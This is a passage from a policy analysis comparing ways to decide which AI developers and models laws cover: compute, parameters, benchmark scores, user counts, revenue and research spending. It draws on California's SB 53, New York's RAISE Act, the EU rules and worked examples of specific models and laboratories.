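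The duties ChatGPT now faces fit the risks of wide use better than the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models do. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to elections, children, fundamental rights and users' mental and physical well-being, and that the Commission can investigate how ChatGPT and related systems work. Outside researchers can also request data to study these risks, which might finally provide some evidence on whether a chatbot's biases change what people think.

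This is a good reason to deal with reach mainly through laws on services, though the approach leaves gaps. A chatbot that never searches the web might not count as a search engine, and a model that thousands of small apps use through an API has no single service with 45 million users. It is also unclear whether the designation covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think these conversations may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

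### Lower thresholds for lighter duties

Outside the EU, lawmakers have set much lower user thresholds for narrower duties. California's AI Transparency Act applies to publicly accessible generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must offer a free tool that detects content from their own system, and must include hidden markers in the images, video and audio it generates. A user count suits this purpose well, because one unlabelled fake image does limited damage but millions of them make it hard to trust any picture. The statute doesn't specify whether the million must be in California. Since it counts visitors, it may also include people who open the page and leave, an issue that Stripchat and the Commission spent almost three years on.

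China's internet regulator proposed separate thresholds for registered and active users in its December 2025 draft on chatbots that imitate human personalities. A provider would need a security assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. An earlier Chinese regulation on data security defines large platforms partly by 50 million registered users or 10 million active ones. The registered threshold is ten times the active one in the draft and five times in the regulation, which gives some idea of how much inactive accounts can inflate a count. The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 registered businesses may also count many inactive accounts.

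Under the decree that implements South Korea's AI Basic Act, a foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it averages at least a million daily users there over three months. A service with a million daily users usually has several million monthly users, so this threshold is much higher than California's, although the duty is lighter. A foreign company with fewer users may still need a representative because of its revenue.

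## What does a developer's revenue or spending say about risk?

A developer's revenue is only indirectly linked to the danger its models pose. Customers pay more for capable models, and a model that sells well usually has many users, but higher sales don't themselves make a model more dangerous. Several legislatures have still put revenue thresholds into their AI laws or bills. A threshold can help a regulator find dangerous models, or it can exempt companies that can't afford to comply. Revenue suits the second purpose well, since a company with $500 million in sales can pay for testers, lawyers and a security team.

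Brundage and colleagues point out that imperfect proxies such as revenue and spending are often easier to administer than a measure of capability, and more predictable for companies. Accountants calculate revenue under standard rules, and using it doesn't require agreement on what a benchmark measures. However, outsiders can check the figure only if a company publishes its accounts, and many AI developers are private companies.

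### How California arrived at $500 million

At the start of July 2025, California's SB 53 used only compute to decide which developers it covered. Its text included a finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured only well-funded developers. By a committee hearing on July 16, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to add a revenue test to protect startups. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer would also need more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year to be covered. The figure came from a proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. Anthropic had also suggested an alternative test of about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, but the amendment included only the revenue test. A company below the revenue threshold would have had no duties under the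 bill, however powerful its model.

In September Wiener raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's later analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists this as one of many concessions to opponents. Two other changes partly offset the increase. The revenue of affiliates now counted, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Developers that met only the compute threshold also kept some duties.

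Those remaining duties are very light. A smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs little more than a contact address, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, and doesn't have to mention risk. Only a large developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and what part outside experts played. It must also give its staff an anonymous way to report dangers and, if it materially changes its risk plan, publish its reasons within 30 days. According to the committee, the fines of up to $1 million also apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law, but the law sets no fine for doing so.

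Three trade groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the bill, arguing that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek and the advice of Bommasani and colleagues against general company thresholds. The objection is sound, although some of the largest developers belong to these groups and would gain if their smaller rivals had the same duties. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That claim is about risk as well as cost, and Anthropic's own history doesn't fit it very well.

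### From spending to revenue in New York

The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Mondaq adds that a company became a "large developer" once it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

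Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, they also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Polk (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

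The switch brought New York into line with California, but it also changed which developers count as large. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on training frontier models and sells nothing would have been a large developer under the first version but isn't under the final one.

By August 2026 three states had enacted laws of this kind, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). Congress may follow with the Great American AI Act, a draft of which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists their duties, which include following a published plan for catastrophic risks and submitting to outside audits.

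Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers". In California, a laboratory without revenue must at least report serious incidents, but under the draft it might have no duties as a frontier developer. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a bill that covers one part of the draft, the audits and transparency reports for large developers.

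### The investors' case for revenue

Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the fullest argument for using revenue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and therefore benefits if legal duties start late in a company's growth. They openly want to protect what they call "Little Tech", and they don't claim that revenue measures danger. They would rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it.

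Their main point is that a model has no single clear cost when several companies built it. Suppose one company spends $40 million on pre-training a model and publishes it, and a second spends $10 million on fine-tuning it. The second company's model cost either $10 million or $50 million, depending on whether the pre-training counts. If the law counts it, the second company needs the first one's accounts to find out whether the law applies to its model.

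DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a more extreme case. DeepSeek made it by training one of Meta's open models on reasoning text generated by its own R1 model. Appenzeller and Perault put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000. Generating the reasoning text probably cost millions, and including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's research behind the model would bring the total to nearly $1 billion. If a statute doesn't define "training cost", the term could refer to any of these figures, and the highest is about a million times the lowest.

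By one estimate, up to 90% of a model's total cost comes before the final training run, in data preparation, experiments and failed attempts. If a law counted all of these costs, a $100 million threshold could apply to a startup whose final run cost $10 million.

Revenue avoids most of these problems because a company can find the figure in its own accounts. Revenue also comes later, since a company needs a product and paying customers before it has much. By then, Appenzeller and Perault argue, the company can afford lawyers and auditors. They admit that a low revenue threshold would still cover startups that spend everything they earn on training.

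The lines they cite run from $5 million in a Colorado proposal to $100 billion in a Texas one and $550 billion in a bill in Congress. The last was an antitrust bill about online platforms, and it let a company qualify by its market value as well as its sales. The table applies these lines, and California's two, to the worldwide revenue of six developers in 2024: about $43 million for Z.ai, $390 million for Anthropic, $3.7 billion for OpenAI, $165 billion for Meta, $350 billion for Google's parent Alphabet and $638 billion for Amazon. (Anthropic's figure is an estimate. Its annualised revenue, the latest month's sales times twelve, grew from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024, and steady growth between the two gives $390 million for the year.)

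| Revenue line | Source | Developers above it |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Colorado proposal | All six |
| $100 million | SB 53 in July 2025 | All except Z.ai |
| $500 million | SB 53 as enacted | OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon |
| $100 billion | Texas proposal | Meta, Alphabet, Amazon |
| $550 billion | Bill in Congress | Amazon |

Appenzeller and Perault suggest the $550 billion threshold as one possible approach. Applied to revenue alone, it would have exempted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which is hard to defend in a law about dangerous models. Even the $100 billion threshold would have exempted OpenAI. Thresholds that high make sense in antitrust law, which addresses companies' market power.

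### Four companies that strain the rule

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a laboratory with funding but no sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, enough to pay for the computing in about forty training runs of 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million each.

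If a laboratory like this trained one such model, it would be a frontier developer under California law, but not a large one. It would have to write a transparency report only if it released a model. The most relevant duty would be to send summaries of risks from internal use, but this applies only to large developers. That leaves little more than incident reports, a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protection for whistleblowers. This is a serious gap, because a company can lose control of a model before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

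Z.ai, a foreign developer of open-weight models, had 2024 revenue of less than a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, yet researchers later used its GLM-5.3 model to build working exploits for Firefox. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying the developer, so revenue can stay low however many people use it. Lowering the revenue threshold still wouldn't bring GLM-5.3 under SB 53, because the law also sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. With 40 billion active parameters, the model would need over 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold in pre-training, more than 25 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

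Z.ai has published its revenue because it sold shares in Hong Kong, but DeepSeek is private, so its accounts would be harder to get. DeepSeek's founder also controls a hedge fund, and a regulator applying California's rule on affiliates would need the fund's accounts too.

A young company can also be bought by a much richer one. Databricks, a data company with over $1 billion in yearly revenue, bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023 for $1.3 billion, when MosaicML's annualised revenue was about $20 million. Under the July version of SB 53, such a developer could have stayed below the revenue threshold if its buyer kept it as a separate subsidiary. The final law adds the owner's revenue to the developer's, probably from the day of the purchase, although a lawyer could argue that the two weren't affiliates in "the preceding calendar year".

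Investors who don't control a developer don't count as its affiliates. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, but the law wouldn't add Amazon's revenue to Anthropic's. This is reasonable for deciding who must answer for the developer's conduct, but it makes less sense for judging whether the developer can afford to comply, since an investment that large can cover a lot of compliance costs.

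IBM, by contrast, is a rich company with a modest model. Its 2024 revenue was $62.8 billion, over 100 times California's revenue threshold. Its Granite 3.0 8B has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of California's compute threshold. A law that used revenue alone would put IBM in the same category as OpenAI. SB 53's compute test excludes IBM, and the law relies almost entirely on that test to identify risky models.

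### Last year's revenue and other businesses

A test that uses the preceding calendar year can be badly out of date for a company that grows quickly. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. By August, its annualised revenue was over $5 billion. But a $500 million test in force that year would have looked at 2024, when Anthropic took in roughly $390 million, and treated it as a small developer until January 2026. The original $100 million line would have covered it. (SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so this gap never arose in practice.)

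A law could shorten the delay by multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four. If Anthropic's revenue grew steadily during 2024, its last quarter would have given an annual figure of about $760 million, and the law would have covered the company a year earlier. This method would be unfair to seasonal businesses, but few AI developers earn most of their revenue in one quarter.

SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Total revenue is a suitable test of who can afford the law's duties, since advertising money can pay for a safety team as well as chatbot money can, but it is a poor measure of how important a company is in AI. South Korea requires a foreign company to have a local representative if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, or if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about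 $7 million).

AI revenue is hard to separate from a company's other revenue. If a company adds an assistant to its office software and raises the price by $3, the AI revenue could be counted as $3 per customer, the full subscription or something in between. Google earns advertising money from search pages that contain AI answers, and no accounting rule determines how much of that money to attribute to the AI answers.

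Even total revenue depends partly on how a developer writes its contracts. When a cloud company sells access to a model for $100 and keeps $20, the developer may record $100 or $80 in revenue, depending on the contract. A developer close to $500 million could therefore rewrite its contracts to stay below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect companies to restructure for this reason. Probably few developers would have reason to, because Brookings counts only five to eight companies under the law, and those it names include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are far above the threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue also prevents the simplest workaround, splitting sales between two companies with the same owner.

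### Counting the cost of a training run

California first tried to use a financial threshold in SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million. According to *SB 1047* (2024), the committee's analysis of the June version, a developer would calculate this cost by multiplying the computing power by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

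The market price is a good choice because a company that trains in its own data centre, or gets a discount from an investor that rents out chips, can't claim a lower cost than anyone else would pay for the same run. Fixing the price at the start also lets a developer work out its status before training. But the words "reasonably assessed" let the developer make the estimate, and it benefits from a low one.

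At $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the $100 million threshold corresponded to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If computing became half as expensive, it would correspond to 2.9 × 10^26. The compute needed to reach a cost threshold therefore rises as chips improve, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers cheaper and cheaper runs. Wiener added the cost test to the bill partly to answer the complaint that the compute threshold would soon cover far more than the most advanced models. This is good for startups, but a dangerous model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would fall below the cost threshold once its training cost dropped to $50 million, even though it would be just as dangerous.

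SB 1047 also addressed models that several companies build in turn. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations of its own, a test that didn't require the original developer's accounts. Because the bill counted only computing power, spending on salaries and data didn't push a startup over the threshold, so Appenzeller and Perault's worry about total research costs doesn't really apply to it.

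Their distillation example does apply, because a run costing $1,000 would stay far below any cost threshold, however much the teacher model cost. New York's first version tried to close this gap by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but the DeepSeek example would have fallen below that limit too. It is also unclear whether SB 1047 would have stopped a developer from spending $90 million on a model, declaring it finished, and then spending another $90 million on further training.

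In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for focusing on "the most expensive and large-scale models" and warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which reserves most of its duties for companies with even more money. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if SB 53's revenue threshold is meant to limit costs, since the new law also requires much less of the companies it covers.

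### Regulating companies by their research budgets

Regulators can also measure spending across a whole company instead of for one training run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the law to regulate large AI developers rather than particular models. Ball had criticised compute thresholds the year before. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration, and would also consider counting only spending on compute.

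Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about developers' duties, since some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled AI agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it. They compare AI developers to banks, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions don't usually make a drug riskier after it leaves the factory.

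Company-wide duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Under SB 53, they must decide which changes are large enough to require a new transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have them report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in their systems, and report again before major decisions.

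These are good reasons to regulate what a company does as a whole, but they don't show that spending should determine which companies the law covers. A law could impose the same duties on anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that as a sensible intermediate step. They argue for a spending test because the companies at the frontier, perhaps five to ten in the United States, change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would have to update the test less often. A high spending threshold would also exempt startups and save the regulator time.

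They also warn against using dangerous abilities to decide whom the law covers. Such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for these abilities, or not to disclose them. A spending test doesn't have this problem, because testing less carefully would reduce a company's research budget very little, if at all.

Spending is more closely linked to capability than revenue is, because research money goes into making better models. Counting planned spending also removes the one-year lag and can catch a laboratory that has no customers. It could still miss Safe Superintelligence, which would spend $750 million a year, below the sample line, if it spread its $3 billion evenly over four years.

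Research spending is harder to measure than revenue. Suppose a company buys $4 billion of chips that will last five years, and uses half of them for research and half for serving customers. Its research spending on chips that year would be $2 billion if the law counts purchases, which is above the threshold, or $400 million if the law spreads the cost over the life of the chips, which is below it. Under the sample text, the result also depends on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of building a model with roughly human-level reasoning or better. A company could describe part of that work as ordinary product development.

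The obvious way to avoid the test is to divide the research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Labour law can treat closely connected firms as a single employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a company. They add that few companies work at the frontier, so an attempt to hide there would be conspicuous. They are probably right about splitting, but their sample text mentions only "an individual or entity" and would need California's wording on affiliates. A less noticeable method is to accept discounted computing from an investor in return for shares. The laboratory's recorded spending then falls while its research stays the same, unless the law requires the computing to be valued at market prices, as SB 1047 did.

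Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that a spending test will miss dangerous models from cheaper developers. DeepSeek put the computing for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million. Even if its research that year had cost fifty times as much, it would have spent under $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the largest developers to keep creating risks of their own, so they think those developers will need special rules even if dangerous abilities spread. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone behind the largest developers. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI, which doesn't require classifying developers.

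## How do the measures sort the same models?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures on the six tests for a good measure and on how often each would need updating. The table gives their ratings for four of the measures. "Capability evaluations" covers both benchmarks and experts' tests for dangerous abilities.

| | Training compute | Number of parameters | Capability evaluations | Number of users |
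|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Low to medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
| Ease of measurement | High | High | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Medium | Low to medium | High |
| Measurable early | Yes | Yes | Before release, but not before development | Sometimes before release, but not before development |
| Outside verification | High | High | Medium | Medium |
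| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium |
| Frequency of updates | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Heim and Koessler call this a "first-pass ranking" and say many of the points need more research. They also criticize capability evaluations more strongly in the text than in the table, describing them as difficult to measure and easy to circumvent. Revenue and spending are not among the eleven measures.

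Compute has the best or joint-best rating on every row except correlation with risk, which fits the paper's advice to use it as an initial filter. But the paper's comparison assumes that everything else about the model stays the same. Developers change a model's design, size and training text together, so two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

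Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. Both developers published the numbers that the compute formula needs. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active ones and 14.8 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3, the formula uses only the active parameters:

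DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure for Llama, which is above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 reaches only a third of the threshold, but someone who mistakenly used its total parameter count would get 6.0 × 10^25 and classify it as above the threshold too.

The hardware figures confirm the lower number. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, so 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. The higher figure would require about 6,200 trillion. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that the H100 is about three times as good as the A100, which would mean roughly 900 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek did part of the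 work in a faster 8-bit format, but even at twice that speed the chips could not have come close to 6,200 trillion. Including the later stages of training would add less than 5% to the chip-hours.

The combined benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues tried out reverses the order. The table adds the 200-billion-parameter line used earlier as an example.

| Measure | Line | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Covered |
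|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama |
| Active parameters | 200 billion (example) | 37 billion | 405 billion | Llama |
| Total parameters | 200 billion (example) | 671 billion | 405 billion | Both |
| Trial benchmark score | 0.99 (GPT-4o) | 1.83 | 0.52 | DeepSeek-V3 |

Total parameters rank the two models in the same order as the benchmarks, but mostly by coincidence. Meta chose not to make Llama a mixture of experts because it wanted training to be as stable as possible. If Llama had been a mixture of experts, its total might well have been higher than DeepSeek-V3's.

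The trial had known faults, so the result should be checked against the developers' own scores. Meta reports 51.1% for Llama on GPQA, whereas the trial recorded 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, though Meta may have used a different set of questions. If published results for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HumanEval replace the trial's where available, the scoring formula gives about 1.95 for DeepSeek-V3, 1.32 for GPT-4o and 1.14 for Llama. The order is the same, but Llama would now exceed a fixed threshold of 0.99 and would stay out of the category only if the regulator also updated GPT-4o's score.

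A measure called effective compute would remove the disagreement. It adjusts training compute for better algorithms by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a weaker model, so measured against Meta's method, DeepSeek-V3's effective compute is above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, at least eleven times its actual compute. However, the result depends on which test is used to compare performance, so it has that test's weaknesses too. Heim and Koessler find effective compute promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

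The benchmark order is probably more useful for judging misuse risk, because a model that is better at science and programming more urgently needs testing for dangerous capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. Neither compute nor the benchmark score shows whether either model was dangerous.

### The gap in later models

Epoch AI lists both compute estimates and index scores for some later models, and the mismatch is sometimes larger.

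| Model | Release | Training compute | Epoch AI's index (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147.1 (144.7 to 153.7) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150.0 (147.3 to 156.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24, likely | 149.7 (146.9 to 156.9) |

The three scores are too close to separate, although Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The nine months between the two models would explain only a factor of two of that difference at the rate of algorithmic progress that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The compute estimate for Grok 4 could be badly wrong, but it would have to be about 50 times too high for the two models to have used the same amount of compute.

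These models would also fall into three different legal groups. Grok 4 is above California's threshold, GPT-5 is between the EU's and California's, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just below the EU's. If the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too low by a little over 3%, the model is actually above the EU's threshold. No outsider can estimate that precisely, so only DeepSeek can say whether the presumption applies.

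Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI has proposed for common limits, also separates models differently from the benchmarks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon had already risen from minutes for GPT-4 to hours for GPT-5. Most of the progress in that period came from training after the text-prediction stage.

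The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during those years and, as it acknowledges, measured perplexity on a small amount of text. Before reasoning models became common, Heim and Koessler rated prediction error as a better guide to risk than compute. These figures still count against that rating.

### Seven current cases

The next table covers a wider range of cases. Its compute estimates apply the formula to active parameters and assume between 14.8 trillion and 36 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on the lower number, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the higher one for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The estimates leave out reinforcement learning.

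The parameter counts and the scores marked AA come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models. The other scores come from Epoch AI's index as of late summer, and the two scales aren't interchangeable.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Total / active parameters | Capability index | Users | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model in Epoch AI's data | – | – | 162.5 | – | Over $5 billion a year (August 2025) |
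| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model | 0.9 to 2.2 × 10^25 (estimate) | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | AA 46 (157.3 for Kimi K3) | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model | 1.4 to 3.5 × 10^24 (estimate) | 552 billion / 16 billion | AA 33 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 4, a European model | 0.5 to 1.1 × 10^25 (estimate) | 1.1 trillion / 52 billion | AA 26 | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini, a small model in a popular product | – | – | 145.8 | Some of ChatGPT's 800 million a week (October 2025) | $3.7 billion (2024) |
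| Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model | – | – | – | A small group of vetted organisations | Over $5 billion a year (August 2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory without revenue | – | – | – | None known | None known |

A dash marks a missing figure. Missing user and revenue figures aren't necessarily secret or unavailable to regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since September, but Fable 5 and GPT-5 mini are on the same scale here.

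Kimi K3's score doesn't depend much on the choice of index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) judged the model comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI's values for those two are within about a point and a half of its value for Kimi K3.

Now suppose a law applied these five lines separately:

- 10^25 FLOP of training compute, as in the EU.
- 200 billion total parameters, the earlier example.
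- A score at least as high as the best model of a year ago, which in December 2026 means 153.1 on Epoch AI's index.
- One million users, roughly the level that Röttger and colleagues had in mind.
- $500 million in revenue, as in California.

| Case | Compute | Parameters | Index | Users | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Probably yes | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
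| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Probably no | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Mistral Large 4 | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| GPT-5 mini | ? | ? | No | Probably yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Probably yes | ? | ? | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | ? | ? | ? | No | No |

The two "probably yes" answers for Anthropic's compute are inferred from an older model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its much more capable successors are unlikely to have used less than a third of that. GPT-5 mini probably passes a million users because OpenAI gave it to free ChatGPT users who had reached their GPT-5 limit, and only one in 800 weekly users would have had to reach it.

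Of the 35 cells, 16 have an answer. The answers agree for three cases (Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Safe Superintelligence) and disagree for another three. Mistral Large 4 has only one answer, so no comparison is possible. Among the 12 pairs of answers for the same case, 7 agree and 5 disagree. These cases are deliberately varied, so the measures may agree more often across all models.

Using California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP instead would exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, though parameters and the index would both include it. Even at 36 trillion tokens, its training compute would be less than a quarter of the threshold, and doubling that to allow for reinforcement learning would still leave it below half. Mistral Large 4 would move from unclear to probably exempt.

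### Why the answers split

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls below the compute line but above the parameter line because it uses only 3% of its parameters on each token. This difference reflects the model's engineering more than its danger. Benchmark scores are more informative about misuse, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than Mistral Large 4 despite having half the total parameters and less than a third of the active ones. If Mistral trained its model on more than about 32 trillion tokens, the EU's compute test would cover Mistral Large 4 but not the higher-scoring DeepSeek model.

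The measures classify GPT-5 mini differently because capability and reach concern different risks. It is much less capable than the best models, so it would be a poor choice for someone planning a cyberattack. But if it gives slightly biased or careless advice, a very large number of people may receive it. The revenue threshold also covers it, but because of OpenAI's total revenue, most of which comes from other models.

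A model's classification under the index can change over time. When OpenAI released GPT-5 mini in August 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of a year earlier, scored 130, so GPT-5 mini would easily have met the one-year rule. It no longer does, though it has not become any safer. The progress of other companies' models is also irrelevant to a risk that comes from wide use.

Claude Mythos Preview has few users because of its high risk. Anthropic restricted access after it saw what the model could do with software flaws. In June 2026, the White House similarly told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that the government was approving access customer by customer because of cyber risk, and that OpenAI hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. A regulator that counted users would have ignored GPT-5.6 while the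 government was most worried about it, and started paying attention only after the government had allowed its release. Hashim also notes that the government had no defined standards or benchmarks for deciding when a model was safe to release.

Models with similar general scores can differ in cyber ability. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored about the same on a general index, but GLM-5.3 clearly beat Kimi K3 on ExploitGym, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 15% on that test. OpenAI reports 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, tested without its usual safeguards, though the test conditions may differ.

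Safe Superintelligence doesn't count as high-risk by user numbers or revenue, in both cases because it has no product. This agreement is misleading because the two results depend on the same fact, so neither confirms the other. Both results would be the same whether the laboratory was running small experiments or training the most powerful model in the world. In the second case, the danger would be loss of control or theft, neither of which requires a customer.

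### What a regulator could find out

Epoch AI's data give no training compute figure for three of the most important models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they do for several weaker models from 2025. For open-weight models, the parameter count alone considerably narrows the range of possible training compute. It is therefore easier to check whether a model from DeepSeek or Mistral crosses a compute threshold than one from Anthropic or Google.

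Heim and Koessler's "high" rating for outside verification therefore describes what is possible with access to the right records. A journalist or a rival company may not be able to do the check, but a European regulator is in a better position because it can request a company's technical documentation. For Mistral Large 4, knowing the amount of training text would settle most of the uncertainty. The total parameter count can't replace that number. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives Mistral Large 3 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. Mistral Large 4's total is 63% higher, but training it on the same text would have taken only 27% more compute.

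Missing capability scores are harder to fill in because someone has to run the tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders couldn't evaluate Claude Mythos 5, a later restricted model, because Anthropic didn't release it publicly. A regulator could demand access, but it would also need the staff and equipment to run the tests.

Even the score of a public model may be ambiguous. Claude Fable 5 has filters that block some requests. Testers who used the model through its API could count a blocked task as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of the tasks in its index, so part of Fable 5's score comes from Opus 4.8. Counting those tasks as failures would measure the product more strictly, but it would understate the model's ability. A thief could run the model without the filters, so a regulator worried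 about theft also needs the unfiltered model's score.

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case, because a regulator may not know there is anything to measure. SB 53 requires almost nothing from such a lab before it releases a model, and an incident report would come too late to serve as a warning. A cloud company's records might reveal a large training run, but only if someone asked for them.

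## How can a law combine measures and keep them current?

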